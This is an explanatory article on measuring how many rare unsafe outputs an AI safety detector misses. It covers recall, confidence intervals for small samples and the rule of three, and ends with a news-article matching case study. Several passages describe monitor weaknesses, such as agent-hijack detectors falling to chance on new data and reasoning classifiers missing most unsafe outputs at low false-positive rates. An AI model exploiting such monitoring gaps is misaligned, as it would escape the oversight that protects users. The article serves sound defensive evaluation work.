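# Estimating how many rare unsafe outputs a detector misses from a small hand-labelled sample

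## What a detector misses, and why accuracy does not show it

Companies that run large language models use automatic detectors to look for unsafe outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon or an agent's attempt to send a user's data to a stranger. A detector may be a trained classifier, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) or a second language model that acts as a judge. OpenAI has used a judge that runs on GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies under 19 categories of misalignment and safety problems. A detector either flags an output or lets it pass, and either decision can be wrong. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. A miss is an unsafe output that the detector does not flag. It can do harm, and it leaves no alert for anyone to investigate.

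Unsafe outputs are usually a tiny share of the total, but there can still be many of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the point that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the detector flags. Recall is the number a safety team most needs and has most trouble measuring, because someone has to label outputs by hand to estimate it, and a labelled sample of ordinary size contains very few unsafe ones. The same difficulty arises in validating a program that looks for pairs of news articles on the same story. One such validation, which rests on 59 matching pairs, could be a model for validating safety detectors.

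### Four counts

An item that truly belongs to the sought class is a positive, whatever the detector made of it. Every other item is a negative. Crossing the truth with the detector's verdict gives four counts, which together form the confusion matrix:

- true positives (TP): unsafe outputs that the detector flags
- false positives (FP): safe outputs that the detector flags
- false negatives (FN): unsafe outputs that the detector does not flag, that is, the misses
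- true negatives (TN): safe outputs that the detector does not flag

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that the detector flags by mistake. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity", and machine learning papers often call it the "true positive rate". Precision can be calculated from the flagged items alone, but recall's denominator includes the positives that the detector missed, which nobody had a reason to read because they weren't flagged.

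### Ten million outputs, two thousand flags

Suppose a model produces 10,000,000 outputs and a detector flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find that 1,000 are unsafe. Nobody has read the other 9,998,000, the unflagged pool. How good the detector is depends on how many unsafe outputs are in that pool, and the table shows two possibilities.

| | If it missed 111 | If it missed 9,000 |
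| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False positives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses | 111 | 9,000 |
| True negatives | 9,997,889 | 9,989,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.011% | 0.100% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| Accuracy | 99.989% | 99.900% |
| **Recall** | **90%** | **10%** |

The flagged pool is the same in both columns, so checking it cannot show whether a detector catches nine in ten unsafe outputs or one in ten. Even checking all 2,000 flags gives only the exact precision, not the recall. A quick look at the unflagged pool does not help much either. With 9,000 misses, about one unflagged output in 1,100 is unsafe, so a reviewer who opened 100 at random would have a better than 90% chance of finding no unsafe outputs.

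Platforms that host users' posts have a similar problem. User reports, like a detector's flags, count only what someone or something has already noticed. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) warn against relying on user reports alone, because many harms are under-reported and some users do not report content they went looking for.

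### Why accuracy stays high

Accuracy barely moves across the table, from 99.989% to 99.900%, while recall falls by 80 percentage points. The true negatives swamp everything else.

If 1,111 of the ten million outputs are unsafe, a detector that flags nothing is wrong 1,111 times and right on 99.989% of outputs. The real detector also makes 1,111 errors (1,000 false alarms plus 111 misses), so the two have identical accuracy. Their accuracy would still be equal if the real detector had 9,000 misses. Flagging nothing produces TP + FN errors and the real detector produces FP + FN, so the gap between them is TP − FP. A detector is therefore more accurate than one that flags nothing only when its precision exceeds 50%, whatever its recall.

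Meteorologists ran into this accuracy paradox in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States and reported that more than 95% of them were correct. The full counts were 28 correct tornado forecasts, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, which gives an accuracy of 96.6%. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been 98.2% accurate. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, also reproduces the counts.

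Finley's forecasts still had some value, because they caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, a recall of 55%, while Gilbert's constant forecast would have caught none. Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score, equivalent to recall minus the false positive rate, which gives Finley 0.523. In the ten-million-output example, this score is 0.90 or 0.10, almost the same as recall, because the false positive rate is so small.

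*Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) reports 87–92% accuracy for four standard credit-risk models on two datasets. On one of the datasets, three of the four models predicted that every applicant would repay, so they missed everyone who did not. According to the paper, a classifier trained to minimise total errors, with the usual cut-off of 0.5, tends to predict the majority class for every case once the minority falls below roughly 10%. Unsafe outputs are often far rarer than that. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns of a similar problem in systems that predict risky behaviour by AI agents, where many correct negatives can keep accuracy high even when the system misses substantial risk.

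### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers who know that accuracy misleads often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. Most detectors give each output a score and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on prevalence, so the area seems a natural choice when positives are rare.

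A detector of rare events can use only a small part of the curve. In the ten-million-output example, the false positive rate is 0.01%, so the working point lies in the leftmost ten-thousandth of the plot. Suppose the detector's recall is only 10% there but reaches 100% by the time the false positive rate is 1%. The area under its curve is then at least 0.99, so a detector with 90% recall at the same working point could score at most 0.01 higher. Operating at the 1% point instead is impractical because reviewers would face about 100,000 false alarms rather than 1,000.

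Researchers disagree about what is wrong with ROC curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that the plots can deceive on imbalanced data because readers misjudge specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. With ten million negatives, a specificity of 99% still means 100,000 false positives. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that imbalance does not inflate the area under the curve. They simulated datasets of 10,000 items with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive, and a given classifier's ROC area held steady across all three ratios.

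They are right about that, but it does not make the full area a good measure of a safety detector. In their own simulations, one classifier does well at low false positive rates and another does badly there, and the full area could not distinguish them. They propose measuring the area only up to a chosen false positive rate. They used 10%, which is a thousand times the rate in the ten-million-output example. The remaining objection, from *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020), is that regions of the curve with high false positive rates can dominate the area despite having no practical importance.

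Prevalence comes back in as soon as one asks about the alerts themselves. Brabec and colleagues give the formula. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) evaluates detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken over. One detector has an ROC area of 0.879, with a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19% at its threshold. If 2% of sessions are attacked, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

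Recall at a stated low false positive rate is more informative because it measures the share of positives a detector catches when false alarms are held to a fixed level. Detectors can rank differently on this measure than on accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared safety classifiers that write out reasoning before their verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning improved accuracy overall, but for a fine-tuned Llama model, averaged over nine safety test sets, it lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning pushed the scores towards the extremes, so the classifiers gave wrong verdicts with near-certainty and no strict threshold could filter them out. On one test set, XSTest, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at its default threshold, where the false positive rate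 was 17.9%, but none at a false positive rate of 1%.

### A benchmark score is not recall on traffic

All of those figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled examples. In the ten-million-output example, recall instead means the share of this model's unsafe outputs to its actual users that the detector flagged.

One difference between benchmarks and real traffic is that benchmarks contain a far larger share of positives. In the eleven evaluations of agent-hijack detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. This surplus does not bias recall, which is calculated only from positives. Brabec and colleagues advise against removing positives from a test set to match the real prevalence, and their formula can adjust the precision for that prevalence afterwards.

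No formula can correct for a benchmark whose positives are of a different kind from those in traffic, so a near-perfect benchmark score is compatible with almost any recall on traffic. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on recorded runs of five commercial models from the AgentDojo benchmark. The ROC areas fell between 0.47 and 0.52, which is chance. The task was learnable, since a simple text classifier trained within AgentDojo reached 0.996. But that classifier had probably learned something shallow, because five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the benign ones, and a real attacker has no reason to use them. Poor transfer is not inevitable. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that prompts a language model and was trained on neither benchmark, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo,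 although its developer, Meta, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the result.

### What a confidence interval claims

Recall on traffic has to be estimated from a sample of traffic. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that a plain random sample estimates accuracy reasonably well but becomes impractical for recall when positives are rare, because only the positives in the sample carry information about recall. A random sample of 10,000 of the ten million outputs will probably give an accuracy estimate within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth. The same sample will contain about one unsafe output if the detector missed 111, and about ten if it missed 9,000. Even 200,000 labels, roughly the number of conversations per model behind OpenAI's estimates of misbehaviour in production, would yield only about 22 positives if the detector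 missed 111.

A recall estimate from so few positives needs a range around it, usually a 95% confidence interval. Suppose a hundred teams each draw a random sample from the same ten million outputs, label it and compute an interval for recall. The true recall is the same for every team, but the intervals differ because the samples differ. If the method works as intended, about 95 of the hundred intervals contain the true recall. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage.

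So the 95% describes how often the method's intervals contain the true recall over many samples. If one team's interval runs from 55% to 98%, that interval either contains the true recall or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) rejects the reading that the true recall has a 95% chance of lying in that range. Giving a probability for this particular range requires a further assumption about which values were plausible before anyone saw the data (a prior distribution), and the result is then a Bayesian credible interval. The 95% is also not how often a repeat of the study would give an estimate inside the first study's interval. In the simplest textbook case, a second study of the same size does so only 83% of the time.

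Very few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false interpretations of a confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference.

For a safety team, the more serious mistake is probably to forget the assumptions behind a 95% confidence interval. Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95% holds only if all of them are true, including random selection. If reviewers labelled only the outputs that users had complained about, or marked some unsafe outputs as safe, the formula would still produce an interval, perhaps a narrow one, but such intervals could miss the true recall far more than 5% of the time.

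## Putting an interval around recall from a handful of positives

Suppose a team labels a random sample of a model's outputs and finds 20 unsafe ones. The detector had flagged 18 of them, so its estimated recall is 90%. How far from 90% could the true recall be? The simplest version of the problem assumes that the labels are right and that the 20 positives are independent, so catching one does not make catching another more or less likely. Positives that come in clusters, such as one user's repeated attempts, carry less information.

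### Only the positives count

In a random sample, the detector catches each positive with probability R, the recall. If the sample holds n positives, the number caught, x, follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(x)=\binom{n}{x}R^{x}(1-R)^{n-x}$$

This formula doesn't use the negatives, so the sample size for recall is the number of positives, not the number of labels. If one team finds 20 positives among 2,000 labelled outputs and another finds 20 among 200,000, and both detectors caught 18, both teams get the same interval. The formula also requires the team to sample flagged and unflagged outputs at the same rate, as Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out for searches of legal documents.

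*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example in which human labellers judged 300 of 2,000 texts positive. A classifier that finds 264 of the 300 has an estimated recall of 88%. The standard textbook method, the Wald interval, gives a range of 84.3% to 91.7%, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 83.8% to 91.2%. With 300 positives, the choice hardly matters. With 30 positives and the same recall, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. (88% of 30 is 26.4, so no real sample would give exactly this result.) A team using the Wald interval might think its detector could be nearly perfect, and would not learn that it might miss more than a quarter of unsafe outputs.

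### Five ways to compute the interval

Write R̂ = x/n for the estimated recall. The **Wald interval** is

$$\hat R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far estimates typically fall from the truth. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a proportion from a large enough sample is approximately normally distributed, so about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If the detector catches 18 of 20 positives, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points and the interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%, even though recall cannot exceed 100%.

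The Wald formula computes the standard error as if the true recall were exactly the 90% observed. Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 drops that pretence. The **Wilson interval** contains every candidate value R that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error is the one that would apply if R were true:

$$|\hat R-R|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

Take 70% as a candidate. If the true recall were 70%, the standard error with 20 positives would be 10.2 points, so an estimate of 90% would be 1.95 standard errors away and 70% would just stay in. With the Wald method's 6.7 points, it is almost three standard errors away and drops out. Solving the inequality, with z = 1.96, gives the limits directly:

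$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat R(1-\hat R)+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Since z² is almost 4, the midpoint is very nearly (x + 2)/(n + 4), which is the estimate after adding two imaginary positives that the detector caught and two that it missed. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, proposed adding those four and then using the Wald formula. The **Agresti–Coull interval** for 18 of 20 is therefore the Wald interval for 20 of 24.

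The **Clopper–Pearson interval** does without the normal approximation and uses binomial probabilities directly. Its limits solve two equations:

$$P(X\ge x\mid R_{\text{low}})=0.025 \qquad P(X\le x\mid R_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

When a detector catches 18 of 20 positives, the lower limit of the 95% interval for its recall is 68.3%. A detector with a true recall of 68.3% would catch 18 or more of 20 positives only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this interval "exact" because it contains the true recall at least 95% of the time, whatever that recall is.

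The **Jeffreys interval** is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior for the recall, which spreads belief over all values from 0 to 1 with some extra weight near both ends. After x catches and n − x misses, the distribution becomes Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to 97.5th percentile. If the detector catches every positive, the upper limit is set at 100%.

| Method | 18 of 20 caught | 20 of 20 caught |
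| --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 68.4% to 98.2% | 80.6% to 102.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 71.6% to 97.9% | 88.3% to 100% |

When the detector catches 18 of 20 unsafe outputs, the methods other than Wald give limits that differ by only a few percentage points. All of their intervals are consistent with a detector that misses 3% of unsafe outputs and with one that misses 28%. These methods differ more when the detector catches all 20, and the Jeffreys lower limit of 88.3% is the outlier. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, consider that limit too high and propose replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson value, 83.2%.

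### Why the Wald interval fails near 100%

When the detector catches all 20 positives, the Wald standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that this makes no sense for a finite sample.

A good detector often catches every positive in a small sample. If its true recall is 95%, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Whenever that happens, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true recall, so the nominal 95% interval has at most 64% coverage. With ten positives, the detector catches them all 60% of the time, and coverage is 40%.

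Anglin's simulation drew random samples of 10 to 250 positives at true recalls of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and measured the coverage of each method's 95% intervals. With high recall and fewer than 50 positives, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. At a true recall of 95%, the simulated Wald coverage was 66% with 20 positives (the exact figure is 64%) and 40.1% with ten. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 positives and a true recall of 95%. Agresti–Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%.

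The basic bootstrap, a popular alternative, did no better than Wald. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the labelled positives and takes the middle 95% of the resulting recall estimates. If the original sample has no misses, the resamples can't have any either, so this interval also shrinks to a point. When true recall was 95%, its coverage was 66% with 20 positives and 38.1% with ten. To correct this, Anglin adds one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss before resampling, which raised coverage to about 95% or above.

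A larger sample does not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage for a proportion of 0.5%, which by symmetry also applies to a detector with 99.5% recall. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 positives but only 79.2% with 592. At 592, the lower end of the interval for a sample with exactly one miss rises just above 99.5%, so the interval no longer contains the true recall. Coverage can still fall to 87.5% in very large samples that meet the condition textbooks often give for using the Wald interval, which is that the expected numbers of catches and misses are both at least five. Nobody can check that condition without knowing the true recall.

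The same formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is common in evaluations of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the CLT intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to 95% coverage at every size. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some CLT intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

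The shortfall can be larger than 2.5 points, because that figure is an average over success rates from 0 to 1 and the formula works best in the middle of that range. At a true recall of 95%, an exact calculation for 100 positives gives coverage of 88%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that central-limit intervals are fine for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They argue for abandoning them anyway because the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, so nobody has to decide when a sample is large enough. That seems right, and the sample for recall on rare outputs is seldom large anyway.

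### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

There is less agreement about what should replace Wald. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 and Agresti–Coull for larger ones, partly because Agresti–Coull is noticeably wider in very small samples. Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull at all sizes because it is simple and has high coverage. Neither picks Clopper–Pearson as the default, although it is the only one of the five intervals that guarantees at least 95% coverage.

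The objection to Clopper–Pearson is that its 95% intervals usually contain the true value more than 95% of the time, which makes them wider. For a sample of 20, Webber reports coverage, averaged over all possible true values, of 97.7% for Clopper–Pearson, 95.3% for Wilson, 95.1% for Jeffreys and 85.1% for Wald. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use a 95% interval take the figure to describe average performance over many problems, not the worst case, and that the approximate methods fit that reading better. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on guaranteed coverage of at least 95%.

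Some regulators insist on an exact interval such as Clopper–Pearson. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that the Clopper–Pearson interval is on average wider than the Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti–Coull interval by about 1/n, which is five percentage points with 20 positives and one point with 100. In the worked example the gap is slightly smaller, at 4.2 points (30.5 for Clopper–Pearson and 26.3 for Jeffreys).

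For a safety detector, recall values close to 1 matter most, so one argument for average coverage does not carry over well. Its defenders note that the approximate methods tend to have their worst coverage for true values close to 0 or 1, which may be of no practical interest. Agresti and Coull's own calculations put the Wilson interval's coverage at only 83.5% with ten positives and a true recall of 98.2%.

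But the direction of the error matters too, because a safety team can tolerate slightly underestimating recall much more easily than believing its detector is perfect when it isn't. In that Wilson example, the interval fails mostly when the detector happens to miss one of the ten positives. The whole interval then lies just below the true recall, so the team thinks its detector is slightly worse than it is. The Wald interval fails in the other direction when it shrinks to 100%, which leads the team to think the detector catches everything.

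Wilson or Agresti–Coull is adequate for a general report of a detector's performance. When a decision depends on the claim, Clopper–Pearson seems worth its few points of extra width, provided the binomial model holds. Its coverage guarantee fails if the positives are clustered or the labels are wrong, and fixing either problem helps more than switching formulas.

### One-sided limits

A safety claim usually has the form "recall is at least L". Nobody objects if the detector turns out better than claimed. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, whereas a one-sided 95% limit puts the whole 5% at the end that matters. The Clopper–Pearson version solves

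$$P(X\ge x\mid L)=0.05$$

If the detector catches 18 of 20 positives, L is 71.7%, while the lower end of the two-sided interval is 68.3%. A team that reports 68.3% as its lower bound is in effect claiming 97.5% confidence. Either bound is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the result and states which one it used.

Methods that work well for two-sided intervals can work poorly for one-sided limits. A two-sided interval can miss too often at one end and too rarely at the other and still reach 95% coverage overall, but a one-sided limit has no second end to offset its bias. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wald and Wilson limits out of the comparison because earlier work found them so inaccurate. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) examined one-sided limits for samples of 20. Its results imply that the Wald lower limit is too high too often when recall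 is high, while the Agresti–Coull limit has a milder bias in the cautious direction. According to Webber, the Wilson lower limit is also too cautious at high recall, and the Jeffreys limit avoids this bias. Clopper–Pearson remains the natural choice when coverage must be guaranteed. With 20 positives, the guarantee lowers the limit by about 2.5 percentage points, which is about half the width it adds to a two-sided interval.

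### The rule of three

The one-sided limit becomes very simple when the detector misses nothing. Let m be the miss rate, 1 − R. The chance of seeing no misses among n positives is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit for m is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-m)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$$

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

$$m\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

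If the detector catches all n positives in the sample, the rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 3/n. With 30 positives and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as 10% (9.5% exactly), so the team can claim a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 20 positives, the rule gives 15% and the exact figure is 13.9%. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the numerator is 3.7 instead of 3.

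Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when a paper reports no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. Drug regulators expect companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

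The rule also applies to reading unflagged outputs. If a reviewer in the ten-million-output example reads 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing unsafe, up to 0.1% of the unflagged pool could still be unsafe, which would mean about 10,000 misses and a recall of about 9%. Webber noticed that an organisation that reports only the point estimate has an incentive to keep its sample small, since a small sample will probably contain no misses and suggest perfect recall. Reporting the limit removes this incentive, because a smaller sample gives a worse limit.

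The rule becomes too pessimistic when a team combines several limits. Suppose unsafe outputs fall into ten equally common categories, and the sample has 30 positives from each and no misses. The rule puts the miss rate below 10% in every category, so averaging the ten limits gives an overall limit of 10%. Pooling the 300 positives gives 1%. The average is much higher because it assumes that every category has a miss rate at its limit at the same time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects more generally that the rule's pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5% when someone combines probabilities. A team should compute the limit once, for the quantity its safety case is about.

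### What a prior adds when there are five positives

With five positives, intervals that use no outside information are almost uninformative. If the detector catches three of the five, the Clopper–Pearson interval for recall runs from 15% to 95%. The team usually knows something about its detector before labelling, for instance from benchmarks or an earlier version, and a Bayesian prior can include that knowledge in the calculation.

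A Beta prior makes the arithmetic easy. Beta(a, b) is roughly equivalent to having already seen a catches and b misses, so the team only has to add the new counts. If the detector catches x of n positives, the result is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The result is a probability distribution for recall, so the team can calculate, for instance, the probability that recall exceeds 80%.

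Suppose two teams have the same five positives. One uses the uniform prior, and the other uses Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%, because its detector did well on a benchmark.

| Probability that recall exceeds 80% | Uniform prior | Beta(18, 2) prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before labelling | 20% | 92% |
| After catching 5 of 5 | 74% | 97% |
| After catching 3 of 5 | 10% | 74% |

The second team remains fairly confident in its detector even though the detector missed two of five unsafe outputs. The team's prior counts as much as twenty observations, so it determines most of the answer, and another team could reasonably have chosen a different prior. This is the standard objection to informative priors. With several hundred positives, the two columns would nearly agree.

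A prior meant to contain no information is still partly open to the objection. If the detector catches five of five positives, the one-sided 95% lower limit for recall is 61% with the uniform prior and 69% with the Jeffreys prior. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses no prior, is 55%. Thulin showed that the Clopper–Pearson interval is essentially the uniform-prior interval with the prior's information removed. In this example, 55% is exactly the limit the uniform prior would give for four of four.

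Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that when an event has not yet occurred and supposedly neutral priors give different results, an analyst should use an informative prior based on what is known and report the whole resulting distribution. They also warn that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation, and conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

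Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad uniform priors, so that the data determine the error bars. An informative prior gives narrower intervals, but it gives the best coverage only if it matches the truth, which the analyst rarely knows. In simulations where models tended to do very well or very badly, the uniform prior's coverage was still generally at least as good as the central-limit method's.

For safety detectors, the main difficulty is finding a reliable source for the prior. Benchmark results are the obvious source, but they may not carry over to new data. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors did no better than chance when they were moved from one set of agent sessions to another. A prior built from the first set would have been narrow and centred on too high a recall for the second, and five positives from the second set would not have corrected it. If a decision has to rest on five positives,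 a team could report the Clopper–Pearson limit as its claim and show separately how the probabilities change under an optimistic and a sceptical prior. If the two priors lead to different decisions, the team needs more positives.

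## What 59 matching pairs of news articles can show

An interval starts to be informative with a few dozen positives. Nicholls and Bright (2018), in *Understanding news story chains using information retrieval and network clustering techniques*, had 59 matching pairs when they tested a program that groups news articles into stories. They had collected 61,864 articles over three months from the websites of six British outlets (the BBC, Guardian, Mail, Express, Mirror and Sun). That is too many to group by hand, because n articles make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and even 100 articles make 4,950.

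The program gives each pair of articles two similarity scores. For the keyword score, it lists up to 100 of each article's most distinctive words, those far more frequent there than in the whole corpus, and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The other score uses BM25F, a search-engine formula that treats one article as a query and rates how well the other matches it, with more weight on rare words and words in the title. The final "ensemble" score is the mean of the two. To save computing time, the program compares only articles published within three days of each other. A clustering algorithm then uses the scores to group the articles.

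To test the matching step, a researcher marked pairs of articles as related or not related. The ensemble's results were:

| | Same story | Different stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program found a match | 49 | 4 |
| Program found no match | 10 | 20,642 |

Recall is 83.1% (49/59) and precision is 92.4% (49/53). Accuracy is 99.9%, but Nicholls and Bright warn readers not to be impressed by it, because answering "not related" every time would score 99.45%.

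The paper gives no confidence intervals. The Wilson method puts recall between 71.5% and 90.5% and precision between 82.1% and 97.0%. The program might therefore miss anywhere from about one in ten matching pairs to more than one in four.

Even an exact 83% would describe only part of the program. The 252 test articles form 31,626 pairs, but the program compares only the 20,705 that fall within the three-day window. A report of a crime and a report of the trial months later therefore do not count as a miss. The clustering step can also change the result in either direction. If articles A and C both match B, the algorithm may put all three in one story even though the program missed the direct match between A and C.

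### Two sets of numbers

The preprint gives two different counts of the pairs the researcher coded. The text reports 6,764 pairs, of which 37 were related, while the table reports 20,705, of which 59 were related.

The table's results are probably correct. Its counts add up and reproduce the stated precision and recall. The text's count of 37 positives can't give a recall of 83.1%, because catching 30 gives 81.1% and catching 31 gives 83.8%. However, the 99.45% in the warning matches the text's figures (6,727 of 6,764), while the table's pairs would give 99.72%. My best guess is that the text's numbers are left over from an earlier round of coding.

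The abstract of the published version, a journal article with the same title (Nicholls and Bright, 2019), does not settle the matter because it gives no pair counts. It describes a corpus of almost 40,000 articles, so Nicholls and Bright evidently changed the data. The University of Oxford holds the replication data (2018), which may allow a recount. The answer makes little difference to the interval, though. If the program had caught 31 of 37, the Wilson interval would run from 69% to 92%.

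### Three matchers with the same recall

In the table, the keyword score and the BM25F score each caught 49 of the 59 matching pairs when used alone. The ensemble also caught 49, so these results give no reason to prefer any of the three on recall.

The equal counts also do not show that the three scores are equally good. If the keyword and BM25F scores missed the same ten pairs, they probably behave alike, but if each missed a different ten, their true difference in recall could be about 15 percentage points in either direction. The preprint does not report which pairs each score missed, what cut-off counted as a match, or how the researchers chose that cut-off. If they chose it by looking at the same 59 pairs, the measured recall is biased somewhat upward, and no interval formula would reveal that bias.

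The three methods differ a little more in precision. The keyword score made five false matches, BM25F made ten and the ensemble made four. The difference of one between the keyword score and the ensemble is negligible. A sign test can compare BM25F with the ensemble. It uses only the unrelated pairs that exactly one of the two got wrong, and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. If all four of the ensemble's errors are also BM25F errors, the split is six to none and the probability is 3%. It rises to 7% if they share three errors and 18% if they share none. So the ensemble may well be more precise than BM25F, but these counts are weak evidence for it, even if every pair is independent.

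### Ten misses could be one story

The pairs are not independent, because a story with k articles yields k(k − 1)/2 matching pairs. A story with five articles yields ten, so all ten misses could come from one story, with the program catching every matching pair from the other stories. The table would be the same if the misses came from ten different stories.

A single odd article can cause several misses. Five articles about the same story form ten matching pairs, and each article belongs to four of them. If one article is very short or describes the event in unusual words, the program may miss all four of its pairs.

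The preprint does not report how many stories the 59 pairs came from. There could be 59 stories with two articles each, or as few as three stories (two with eight articles and one with three). In the full corpus, the program found 8,410 stories within individual outlets, of which 4,412 had just two articles. Only 4% had more than ten, but the story sizes that Nicholls and Bright report imply that this 4% supplied over half of all matching pairs, before allowing for the three-day window. Recall over pairs therefore probably depends heavily on a few large stories, and it could be quite different from the average recall per story.

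### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for clustered data, because interviewing ten people in one street is less informative than interviewing ten people in ten towns. Anglin applies it to text classifiers. Suppose positives come in clusters of B, and let ρ (the intraclass correlation) be the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. If the program either catches or misses whole stories, ρ is 1. If knowing that it caught one pair is no help in predicting whether it caught another from the same story, ρ is 0. Clustering multiplies the variance of the recall estimate by the design effect:

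$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(B-1)$$

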